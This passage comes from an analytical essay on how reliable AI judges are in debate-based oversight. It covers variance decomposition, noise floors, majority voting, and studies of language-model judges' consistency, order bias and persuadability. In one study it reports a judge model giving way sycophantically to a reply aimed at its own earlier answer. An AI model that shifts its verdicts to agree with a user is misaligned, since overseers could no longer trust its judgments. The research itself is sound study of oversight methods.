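| Fleiss' kappa between judges | −0.11 | 1 |

An experimenter who gave each run to a new judge would see only the first and fourth rows, and couldn't distinguish between the questions. An experimenter who reported only Fleiss' kappa would call the nurse's verdict perfectly reliable, even though another run would be as likely to reverse it as to repeat it.

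The remedies differ too. A single judge could hear 100 more runs of the doctor's question and give the same verdict every time, so only more judges would reveal the split. On the nurse's question, 100 more judges of one transcript would all agree, so only more runs would help. The judges split on the doctor's question because of some steady difference between them, perhaps in values, and the debate doesn't change their verdicts. On the nurse's question, something in the speeches decides the verdict for every judge. It could be an important consideration or a misleading story that comes up in half the runs, and the counts would be the same either way.

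A third way to get 50 verdicts each is for every judge to decide at random on every transcript, which would make judge agreement and run agreement both about 0.5. But the grid would look the same if each judge had a firm, personal reaction to each transcript. To tell these cases apart, the judges have to read the transcripts again. Judges who decide at random would repeat about half their verdicts, and those with firm reactions would repeat them all.

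### The crossed design

An experiment can separate these sources if every judge reads the transcript of every run of every question more than once. Twenty questions with ten runs each, ten judges and three readings per transcript by each judge would take 6,000 verdicts, which is feasible with AI judges and very expensive with people. Statisticians call this a crossed design, although each run belongs to a single question, since the third run of the doctor's debate has nothing in common with the third run of the nurse's.

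The standard way to analyse it is generalizability theory, which Cronbach (1972), in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, developed for psychological and educational tests. Code each verdict as $X=1$ for "permissible" and $X=0$ for "impermissible", and write

$$X=\mu+\nu_q+\nu_r+\nu_j+\nu_{qj}+\nu_{rj}+\varepsilon$$

The average verdict is $\mu$. The other terms, each with its own variance, are the effects of the question, the run, the judge, the judge's particular response to the question, the judge's particular response to the run, and whatever changes when the judge re-reads the same debate. Verdicts have to be coded by the content of the answer. If "side A" means "permissible" on some questions and "impermissible" on others, a judge's consistent leniency won't show up as a judge effect.

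In this invented example, half of all verdicts are "permissible", so the total variance is 0.25. The last column gives the nearest term from *Noise*, the 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variability in human judgment.

| Source | Variance | Term in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.08 | None: cases really differ |
| Run | 0.04 | None |
| Judge | 0.01 | Level noise |
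| Judge by question | 0.05 | Stable pattern noise |
| Residual: judge by run | 0.03 | Stable pattern noise |
| Residual: re-reading | 0.04 | Occasion noise |

Because each verdict is 0 or 1, the chance that two verdicts differ is twice the sum of the variances they don't share. Two readings of one transcript by one judge share everything except the last row, so they differ $2\times0.04$, or 8%, of the time, which is the noise floor. A new run before the same judge also changes the run and judge-by-run parts, so agreement between runs is $1-2(0.04+0.03+0.04)=0.78$. Agreement is 0.74 when a new judge reads the same transcript, and 0.66 when both the run and the judge are new.

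An experimenter can also work backwards from four agreement rates to get most of the table. Judge agreement falls from 0.74 to 0.66 when the run changes as well, and half the difference, 0.04, is the run variance. Run agreement falls from 0.78 to 0.66 when the judge changes as well, and half of that difference, 0.06, is the sum of the judge and judge-by-question variances.

Separating the two parts of the residual requires repeated readings of the same item. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) applied the theory to about 350,000 judgments by AI judges, collecting three readings per item and pointing out that an experiment with only one can't calculate its own noise floor. Small samples can also produce negative variance estimates. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting these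 to zero.

Leaving a term out of the model can be worse than estimating it badly. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives formulas for a design of scenarios, generated responses and judges, with a single residual that includes how each judge responds to a particular scenario. Applying them to the doctor's and nurse's questions together gives a residual variance of 0.07. All of it comes from five judges being lenient about the doctor and five being strict, while both groups are average about the nurse. The residual looks like random noise, even though there was no randomness in how the judges read the transcripts.

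### What counts as noise

Level noise is the difference between judges in how lenient they are on average. Pattern noise covers differences that depend on the case, such as a magistrate who is harsh in general but easy on white-collar criminals. Occasion noise is what changes when the same person sees the same case on a different day. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the relation

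$$\text{system noise}^2=\text{level noise}^2+\text{pattern noise}^2$$

and Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, give the book's further division of the second part:

$$\text{pattern noise}^2=\text{stable pattern noise}^2+\text{occasion noise}^2$$

If each transcript counts as a case, squared level noise in the table above is 0.01 and squared pattern noise is 0.12. System noise is the square root of 0.13, or 0.36, and two judges of the same transcript disagree $2\times0.13$, or 26%, of the time. A noise audit has no counterpart to the run, because everyone in it gets the same case file. An audit of the nurse's question that used a single transcript would find no noise.

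Level noise alone is a poor measure of disagreement. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the standard deviation of the judges' average verdicts and incorrectly states that it is zero only if the judges make identical decisions. If one magistrate grants bail to only the first 50 of 100 defendants and another to only the last 50, they disagree about every defendant, but both have an average of 0.5, so level noise is zero.

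Doherty and colleagues object more deeply to the book's term "stable pattern noise". Their research tradition calls this a judge's policy, which reflects the judge's goals, values, training and experience. They argue that differences in policy deserve careful examination because they often reflect honest differences of opinion. This argument is especially strong for moral questions. Five judges who always side with the patient and five who always side with the stranger are noisy only if we assume there is one verdict they should all have reached. Occasion noise is harder to defend in this way.

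The variances also show where to spend effort. Anand was measuring how well AI judges can rank AI systems, and showed that with a single judge, reliability has a ceiling that no number of test items can raise, because the judge's particular response to each system never averages out. The same is true of debates. With one judge and unlimited runs, the share of variance in the average verdict that comes from the question is, in our example,

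$$\frac{0.08}{0.08+0.01+0.05}=0.57$$

With unlimited judges and one run, the ratio is $0.08/(0.08+0.04)=0.67$. The denominator includes the judge's general leniency because it can affect which side of a question wins. Anand's formula leaves leniency out because it cancels when a judge ranks systems.

In Anand's measurements on MT-Bench, a widely used set of questions, the ceiling for scores from 0 to 5 was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges and 0.80 with the six most current ones. It rose to 0.99 when judges instead picked the better of two answers, as a debate judge does, which is encouraging for debate. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second, so this format needs to be run in both orders.

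### Subtracting the noise floor

A judge that changes its verdict between two runs might also have changed it on rereading the same material. Yorke (2026) corrected for this in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, a study of how much an AI judge's instructions matter. The study used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts on which a judge compares answers from two AI models. Yorke kept the answers fixed and had GPT-4.1 judge them under eight sets of instructions. The judge read each pair in both orders and could call a tie. Yorke repeated the judging under each set with nothing changed and the randomness setting at zero.

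Even so, the judge changed its win, tie or loss on 21.2% of prompts when nothing had changed. With new criteria that put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the default instructions. Yorke defines the excess over test-retest disagreement as

$$\text{excess}=d_{AB}-\frac{d_A+d_B}{2}$$

where $d_{AB}$ is the rate of change between two setups and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their own noise floors. The floor under the new criteria was 19.3%, so the excess is 26.9 minus 20.25, or 6.7 points. Roughly three quarters of the apparent effect of the new criteria was noise that would have been there without them.

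Algebra shows why it makes sense to average the two floors. Suppose there are no ties, and a judge picks side A with probability $p$ in one condition and $q$ in the other. Then $d_{AB}=p(1-q)+q(1-p)$, $d_A=2p(1-p)$ and $d_B=2q(1-q)$, and the excess simplifies to $(p-q)^2$, which is zero only when the two probabilities are equal. Subtracting only one floor doesn't guarantee this. If $p=0.5$ and $q=1$, the verdict differs between conditions half the time. Subtracting the first floor leaves 0, subtracting the second leaves 0.5, and subtracting the average leaves 0.25.

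The choice of floor matters in Yorke's results. When the judge gave a verdict without reasoning first, 41.6% of outcomes differed from the default setup's. Repeating the no-reasoning setup changed only 5.6% of outcomes, far fewer than repeating the default did. Subtracting that 5.6% floor from the 41.6% leaves an excess of 36.0 points, while subtracting the default's floor leaves 20.5 and subtracting the average of the two leaves 28.2. Most of the changed outcomes became ties, and only 4.0% of prompts had a different winner.

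For debates, the two conditions are two runs of the same question. The judge reads each transcript at least twice, and the experimenter subtracts the average rate at which verdicts change on re-reading from the rate at which they change between runs to get the excess. In the invented table, the excess is 22% minus 8%, or 14 points. Since the excess is a squared difference, a small excess can reflect a much larger difference in side A's chance of winning. If verdicts change on 10% of re-readings and 12% of new runs, the excess is 2 points. The square root of 0.02 is 0.14, so side A's chance of winning would typically differ by about 14 percentage points between runs.

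Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) identified a weakness in this correction in *JudgeSense*, which tests whether rewording an instruction changes an AI judge's verdict. A judge that already disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, so noise can look like stability. Suppose a judge always picks A on one run and B on another, which gives an excess of 1. If the same judge answered at random half the time, its probabilities of picking A would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the excess would drop to 0.25 even though the speeches influenced its other answers just as much. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the corrected figure for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

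More readings per transcript allow a more precise correction for random variation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) measures whether paraphrases change an AI system's moral verdicts, using five paraphrases with 100 trials of each. Random variation adds about $p(1-p)/n$ to the variance of a rate $p$ measured from $n$ readings, and the method subtracts this amount from the variance between paraphrases. If we apply the method to runs with 100 readings each, a variance of 0.0100 between runs around an average of 0.5 leaves 0.0075 after subtraction, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With ten readings per run, we would have to subtract 0.025, which is more than the observed variance. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, recommends at least five readings for ordinary reporting of AI judges.

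Each repeat reading also has to be a new answer from the judge, because stored copies make judges appear perfectly consistent. Anand's first attempt to measure the noise floor failed because the service relaying his requests had stored the earlier answers and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeat readings.

An experimenter should measure the floor on the same questions as the runs, because it varies so much between close and easy cases. In Yorke's study, unchanged repeats altered 43.4% of outcomes where the judge had been exactly balanced, and about 5% where its preference was strongest. A floor from easy factual questions would be much too low for finely balanced moral ones. Overall scores can't replace this measurement, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between the default setup's first two readings, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other,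 but the total score moved by only about one point out of 100.

The same reasoning applies to agreement between different judges. GPT-4.1's kappa with two other AI judges was 0.55 and 0.44, while its kappa with its own unchanged repeats was only 0.76. Yorke argues that 0.76 is a fairer benchmark than a perfect 1, though not a strict upper limit. The comparison is rough because the other judges ran once, months earlier, and under somewhat different settings.

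### How many runs a majority needs

If single verdicts are unreliable, an obvious remedy is to hold many debates and take the majority. When side A wins each run independently with probability $p$, above one half, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance that A wins the majority is about

$$n\approx\frac{1.645^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

| Chance that A wins one run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 6,800 |
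| 0.55 | 270 |
| 0.60 | 65 |
| 0.70 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 7 |

Halving the distance between the rate of A verdicts and one half roughly quadruples the number of runs needed for an equally reliable majority. The close questions that most need a majority therefore take far more runs than those whose verdicts were already fairly stable. Even 270 runs don't make the result fully repeatable when each run has a 55% chance of going to A. The majority then has a 95% chance of going to A, so two independent majorities disagree 9.5% of the time.

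A majority also doesn't show that repeated runs favor one verdict. If $p$ is exactly 0.5, ten runs still split 7–3 or wider 34% of the time. An experimenter would need about 780 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a $p$ of 0.55 from 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level.

The votes also have to be independent. With the variances in the invented table, 100 judges who all read one transcript give only about as much information as four judges who each hear a fresh run, because anything peculiar to that transcript affects all 100. The majority vote among randomly chosen judges that Irving and colleagues suggest would remove some differences between judges, but not the effect of an accident in the one debate they all heard.

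A majority vote over repeated runs reflects how the procedure usually decides, including any bias its judges share. Suppose B has the better reasons, but the judge leans toward A and picks A in 76% of runs. The majority of nine runs then goes to A 96% of the time, so the extra debates make the verdict more stable but also more often wrong.

The bias that a panel of judges shares is hard to measure. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared three AI judges with human votes on which of two AI responses was better. All three judges disagreed with the human on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons, so a majority vote could not have matched the human on those items. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but each human vote came from one user, and three good judges would all disagree with a user who had unusual taste. The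 data can't separate the two explanations. A moral question without an answer key lacks even a reference vote that everyone accepts, so a bias common to every judge would appear in the statistics only as high agreement.

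## Repeated verdicts from AI judges on moral and legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often AI judges change their verdicts when given the same hard legal question repeatedly. The study used 500 cases in which the judges of a US federal appeals court had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each party, with instructions to make both arguments equally strong. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. The 2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then decided every case 20 times with the randomness setting at zero.

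Over 20 readings of each case, Claude gave at least one verdict for each party on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%. A single stray verdict is enough for a case to count, so these percentages overstate the noise floor, which is how often two readings of the same case differ. Two readings chosen at random differ 10% of the time if a model splits 19–1 on a case, and 53% of the time if it splits 10–10. The noise floor must therefore be between 1% and 6% for Claude, 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, and 5% and 27% for Gemini. GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many cases with only a few stray verdicts, so their noise floors are probably towards the lower end of these ranges.

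Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from the bench after he tossed a coin in a custody case. The models, however, gave reasons for their verdicts, and a legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and each of the three models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. Deciding whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence requires similar weighing. A well-reasoned opinion from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that the judge would reach the same verdict again.

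Most of the instability was specific to one model, which suggests that the closeness of the cases was not the main cause, since close cases should have been unstable for all three models. All three gave unstable verdicts on 24 of the 500 cases, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, but the correlation in stability between any two models was only 0.12 to 0.18. An experimenter therefore can't rely on tests of one judge to find the risky questions for another.

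Different models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of verdicts, but with the real court on only 46% to 54%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one party in each case, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers. If the summaries were responsible, some of the agreement between models would come from how o1 wrote up the case.

### Newer judges on easier material

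Newer judges have given more consistent verdicts in tests, though on less demanding questions. Ayyagari had four judges compare chatbot answers with a fixed reference answer, ten times each, again with the randomness setting at zero. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two readings of the same comparison gave different verdicts 4.9% of the time on the Arena-Hard prompts and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, another set of general prompts, counting a change between a win and a tie as a difference. The rate was 6.4% in an earlier pilot with 50 prompts. Across all four judges, it ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7%. The true rates may be higher, because the cloud service may sometimes have returned stored answers.

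Gemini's average disagreement rate of 4.9% came mostly from a few items. On the items where it ever changed its verdict, two readings differed about 40% of the time, roughly what an 8–2 or 7–3 split would produce. Dividing 4.9% by 40% suggests that its verdict changed on about one item in eight and was almost perfectly steady on the rest.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or whether an AI system had written it. The researchers repeated each request ten times, repeated it with random strings of characters added to the instructions, and presented two opposing arguments in both orders. Averaged over these tests, the rate at which verdicts changed ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning switched on. A judge that is steady on repetition but sensitive to order could still have a low average.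 On the half of the tasks that used a five-point scale, only moves of two or more points counted as changes, so the figures exclude smaller shifts.

None of these experiments involved a debate. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models read both sides' arguments in a single summary, and Ayyagari's judges compared answers to ordinary requests. *Jagged Judges* used opposing arguments in its ordering test, but neither side replied to the other. These studies show how much an AI judge's verdicts can vary even when no advocates are generating new speeches.

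### Moral debates before one judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, come closest to measuring whether repeated runs agree on moral questions. They started with 250 moral or causal scenarios and 50 contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They then dropped the questions on which the wording changed a debater's answer, which left 145 of the 300. The remaining questions include whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and whether a judge should take a bribe.

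The bribery question is hardly balanced, and this selection may have removed many of the questions that were. Evidence for this comes from a 2023 study by Scherrer and colleagues, cited in *Jagged Judges*, which found that language models are more sensitive to wording on ambiguous moral questions. Their dataset supplied 200 of the original 300 questions.

The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words. In the sequential format, the second debater read the first one's speech before replying. In the simultaneous format, neither saw what the other was writing, so the researchers could reverse the debaters' order in every debate. For comparison, they also ran a format called consultancy, in which one advocate argued for one side and answered the judge's questions.

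The judge picked the same side in 77.7% of verdicts with one advocate, 85.9% in sequential debates and 84.5% in simultaneous ones. Carro and colleagues give no formula for this agreement, but their chart treats 50% as the lowest possible value. That fits the share of verdicts that went to the more popular side of each question, but not the share of pairs of verdicts that match, which can fall below 50%.

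A majority's share looks high even when a judge tosses coins, because one side usually gets ahead by luck. For an even number of tosses $n$, its average is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2^{\,n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2}$$

The table compares the reported shares with this baseline and converts them into the chance that two verdicts on the same question match. The conversion gives a range because the published averages don't show how agreement varied between questions. The lower end is the chance if every question had the average share, and the upper end is the chance if the questions were either evenly split or as lopsided as the results allow.

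| Format | Verdicts per question | Majority's share | Share with coin tosses | Chance that two verdicts match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 8 | 77.7% | 64% | 0.60–0.75 |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% | 0.74–0.85 |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% | 0.73–0.81 |

The judge's verdicts were far from random, but between 15% and 26% of pairs of verdicts in the sequential format contradicted each other. In the simultaneous format, no question got the same verdict all 24 times, not even the one about bribery.

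These figures only approximate agreement between repeated runs of the same debate, because the debaters also changed from one verdict to the next, and often so did who defended which side. Repeating a debate between the same two models on the same sides might give steadier verdicts, but more evenly balanced questions would probably give less steady ones. The judge ran at its default settings and never read the same transcript twice in the same order, so its own inconsistency can't be measured and subtracted from these figures.

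The debaters' own answers had varied much less. When Carro and colleagues asked each debater the same question six times without a debate, the variation was equivalent to one different answer in six on only 2% to 5% of questions. It would be useful to know whether the judge's answers were equally consistent before the debates.

### Why the same side kept winning

The results from single advocates partly support Carro and colleagues' suspicion that the judge's leaning explains much of this stability. Each of the four models argued once for each side of a question, so a judge that always believed the advocate would have split its eight verdicts evenly, giving the majority a 50% share. The majority's share was 77.7%, so the judge must often have rejected one side even when nobody was arguing for the other.

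The contests between debaters suggest the same thing. The strongest debater, o3, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, but that figure seems to exclude ties. Carro and colleagues dropped ties from their significance tests and report 185 decisive contests in the simultaneous format. Six pairings on 145 questions make 870 contests, so about four in five apparently tied. That would happen if the same side won no matter who defended it. It could also happen if the judge always picked the debater in the same position, but then the verdicts for each side would have been much more evenly divided.

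A side could also win this consistently because it had better reasons, as in the threshold model, or because the debaters believed in it. All four debaters had higher ratings when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand. If they all favoured the same side, its case would have been stronger in almost every debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that future work measure judges' beliefs before the debate, which would show how much the verdicts followed those beliefs.

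Models won more debates when they argued for their own earlier views. Yet when GPT-5-chat compared the arguments each model had written for and against that model's earlier view, it rated the arguments *against* the view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't believe, like lying, leads to more elaborate arguments. That could explain the ratings, but not why the better-rated arguments lost more often. Those losses would make sense if the judge shared the debaters' beliefs and so already agreed with the other side.

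*Jagged Judges* cites Radharapu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models tend to take strong positions on tasks where there is clearly no consensus. An AI judge could therefore give very stable verdicts on a question that divides people evenly.

### Did the last word decide the debates?

In sequential debates, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance in five of the six pairings. Carro and colleagues attribute this to the second speaker having an extra opportunity to attack and the last word.

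But the second speaker may have won more often because of the side it defended, not because it spoke second. The first speaker chose a side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with that speaker's own beliefs. A model that believed in doing its duty, for example, might read that the judge was a vindictive vigilante. The first speaker often chose the side that this judge would like, which left the second speaker to defend the side the first one believed in. The real judge had no such personality and was only told to be objective. If it shared the first speaker's belief, it would favor the second speaker's side more often.

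Having each model open one of the two debates doesn't fix this. Suppose both models choose side A when they speak first. Side B then goes second in both debates, so a judge who prefers B will make speaking second look like an advantage. If speaking last does help, it would also make the verdicts more consistent, because it would help B both times. This probably wasn't the main cause of the stability, though, because agreement was nearly as high in the simultaneous format, where each side appeared in both positions.

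### Judges that hold a view and judges that guess

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the verdict depends on who argues the case. They used 15 split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI advocates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party. A judge read the facts, the legal issue and one argument from each side, written by different advocates. The advocates never replied to each other, so this was simpler than a debate. The researchers ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge set-ups, which covered large and small models with different amounts of reasoning.

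They assigned advocates to sides and cases at random. If a judge's verdicts don't depend on the advocates, each advocate should therefore win about half the time. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests, the judge's persuadability is

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75% of the contests, $p_2$ is 0.25. The score for a group of advocates is the sum of $|m_1-m_2|$ over every pair, divided by twice the total number of contests. Adding 0.5 to either score gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

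Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. Even a judge that tossed coins would get a positive score, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. Each pair met about 100 times under each condition, so a coin-tossing judge would average about 0.04, equivalent to a 54% win rate for whichever advocate happened to be ahead. Suttle and Lillis found that every judge was significantly more persuadable than chance, but the 58% judge was only about four points above this baseline.

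Another weakness of the score, shared by any overall win rate, is that a judge looks unpersuadable whether it sticks to a firm view of every case or can't tell which argument is better and picks a party at random.

Suttle and Lillis used several further tests to tell these judges apart, first looking for cases in which a judge significantly favoured one party across all the arguments. The large commercial models did so in 73% to 87% of cases, compared with 40% to 53% for GPT-5 nano at its lowest reasoning setting. This suggests that the large models had leanings that did not come from the arguments. But a judge with a significant preference can still give inconsistent verdicts. With about 40 trials per case, a 27–13 split is significant, yet two verdicts drawn from it would match only 55% of the time.

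They then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the pair with the largest gap in persuasiveness. They also measured how consistently each judge decided the cases without arguments. Finally, they gave each judge an unopposed argument by GPT-5.1 for the party it had ruled against without arguments. The table shows six of the 20 set-ups.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Verdicts changed by order reversal | Majority's share with no arguments | Verdicts changed by one opposing argument |
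|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 61% | 11% | 92% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 97% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 93% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 26% | 94% | 93% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 71% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano | 59% | 58% | 72% | 82% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it in the last three columns. GPT-5 nano is at its lowest reasoning setting, and the other models are at the higher of their two settings.

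Five of these judges look almost the same in the first column, but the last column shows that Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.1 rarely abandoned their initial verdicts, even when they heard only the opposing case, while Magistral and GPT-5 nano nearly always did. Those two looked hard to persuade when both sides argued because each side persuaded them and they couldn't reliably tell which argument was better. GPT-5 nano did respond to the arguments, since a judge that decided at random would have changed its verdict only about half the time. But when it had to choose between two arguments, swapping their order changed the winner in 58% of trials, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random.

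Qwen3-32B's verdicts show that a judge can be easy to persuade without being random. A single opposing argument changed its verdict 93% of the time, more than for any other judge. When both sides argued, it gave the stronger advocate nearly 70% of the wins, so it could tell the advocates apart. That ability would help it much less if the advocates were equally strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were usually the most evenly matched advocates, but Suttle and Lillis don't report how often verdicts on the same case repeated when those two debated.

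How researchers present the opposing argument also affects how often a judge changes its verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when the argument came in a fresh request, but 55% when it came as a reply to the judge's own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They think that hearing two advocates largely removes the problem, because the judge has no single user's position to agree with.

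### How much did order matter?

Reversing the order of the parties changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts across the 20 set-ups. A steady preference for the first or second position explains only part of this. For example, GPT-5.1 picked the first party 51% of the time, yet reversing the order still changed 17% of its verdicts. Either the order helped the first party in some trials and the second party in others, or the judge was inconsistent.

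To rule out inconsistency as an explanation, Suttle and Lillis compared these rates with the judges' consistency without arguments, which ranged from 71% to 97%. They concluded that order had a larger effect than ordinary instability for almost every judge. But they measured consistency as the share of verdicts that went to the more common side, which isn't on the same scale as a rate of changed verdicts. If that share averages $m$, two verdicts on the same case differ between $1-m$ and $2m(1-m)$ of the time, depending on how the minority verdicts are spread across cases.

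For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gives a noise floor of 3% to 6%, well below the 18% of verdicts that changed when the order did. For Qwen3-32B, the noise floor is 6% to 11%, and 26% of verdicts changed. The evidence of an order effect is much weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a noise floor of 8% to 15% and 11% of verdicts changed, and for Magistral, with a noise floor of 29% to 41% and 38% changed. For these two judges, the changed verdicts could all be noise.

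Even this comparison is rough, because hearing arguments may make a judge more or less consistent. A better control would have been to have the judges reread the same arguments in the same order. The researchers chose the most unequal pair of advocates because order should matter least when one argument is clearly stronger, so its effect is likely to be larger when the advocates are equally persuasive.

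### Better legal points or better presentation?

A stronger advocate might win by finding a legal point that the weaker one missed, or by presenting the same points better. Suttle and Lillis think the first is more likely to improve the decision, since it gives the judge something new to consider.

To test whether weaker advocates were losing because they lacked good points, the researchers gave the advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. If that was the reason, the summary should have narrowed the gap. It did so for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

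Suttle and Lillis then made each of two advocates argue against itself before four judges, with the summary on one side only. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The weaker advocate, GPT-4o, gained more than GPT-5.1. They calculate a probability of 0.004 for an 8–0 result by chance, but this treats the match-ups as independent, even though different judges decided contests drawn from the same stock of arguments. The consistent direction still suggests that legal content has some effect, though probably a modest one, since only one of the eight results was significant on its own.

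Evidence from the three legal systems is harder to interpret. Judges were more persuadable on US cases than on Irish ones in 34 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis assume that AI models know more US law than Irish law, and reason that if judges are easier to persuade where they know more, they must be responding to the law itself. But they had also considered the opposite prediction, that a judge who knows the law well would rely on it and be harder to persuade. With only five cases per country, the difference could also come from the particular cases.

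Two law graduates ranked the advocates somewhat differently from the AI judges. They read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same party, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs (kappa = 0.12), so their ratings are a weak standard for deciding whether the AI judges responded to the right features.

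The AI judges didn't all respond to the same features either. The side that made more separate points won 55% to 59% of the time before the four Qwen judges, but only 43% to 45% of the time before the two Gemini 3 Pro judges. Two advocates who are evenly matched on average could therefore get opposite verdicts from a Qwen judge and a Gemini judge because one made five points and the other three.

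## What happens to verdicts when both debaters get stronger

Several experiments have made both debaters more persuasive, mostly to test whether the judge then picks the correct answer more often. The researchers reported accuracy rather than how often repeated runs of a debate gave the same verdict. But when a question has only two possible answers, accuracy limits how often two runs can disagree.

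If the judge picks the correct answer to a question in a share $a$ of runs, run agreement is $a^2+(1-a)^2$, since two wrong verdicts always match. Over a set of questions, some harder than others, the average agreement is

$$R=\bar a^2+(1-\bar a)^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)$$

where $\bar a$ is the average accuracy and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is its variance between questions. A variance can't be negative, so the first two terms give the lowest possible agreement. This floor is 0.52 when the judge is right 60% of the time, 0.68 at 80% and 0.91 at 95%.

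Agreement between runs can fall even as higher accuracy raises the minimum agreement possible. A judge who is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest gives the same verdicts in every run, so agreement is 1. If stronger debaters raised accuracy to 80% on every question, agreement would drop to 0.68. Rising accuracy therefore rules out very unstable verdicts but doesn't show that verdicts have become more stable.

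### Choosing more persuasive speeches

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known of these experiments, the Anthropic study that Quanta Magazine described. Two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotes that matched the text. Each debate had three rounds, and neither debater saw the other's speech until the round ended.

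To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model write up to 32 versions of a speech, while another model that hadn't read the story chose the most convincing. This is the drafting strategy from the theory section. Some debaters also revised their speeches after criticism. Combining these methods with four language models produced 20 debaters, which the researchers ranked using Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share

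$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

of their debates, averaged over both sides.

Khan and colleagues also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters got higher ratings when defending the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When each debater faced a copy of itself on 400 new questions, the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In the threshold model, this would happen if extra strength widened the merit gap by more than it increased luck.

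With the strongest debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% after hearing a single advocate and 48% with no help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% with no help. By the Elo formula, a copy defending the correct answer would need a rating about 200 points higher than its opponent's to win 76% of debates, and about 350 points higher to win 88%.

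The human results also suggest how often judges would actually agree. Several people judged each question, and combining their answers, with more weight on confident ones, gave an accuracy of 95% to 98%. Combining votes can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, so most of the errors must have been scattered across questions. If a large panel would be right on 98% of questions, two individual verdicts would agree between 79% and 90% of the time. The lowest possible rate at 88% accuracy is 79%. Agreement would reach 90% only if, apart from the 2% of questions the panel got wrong, all the errors were on questions that split the judges evenly.

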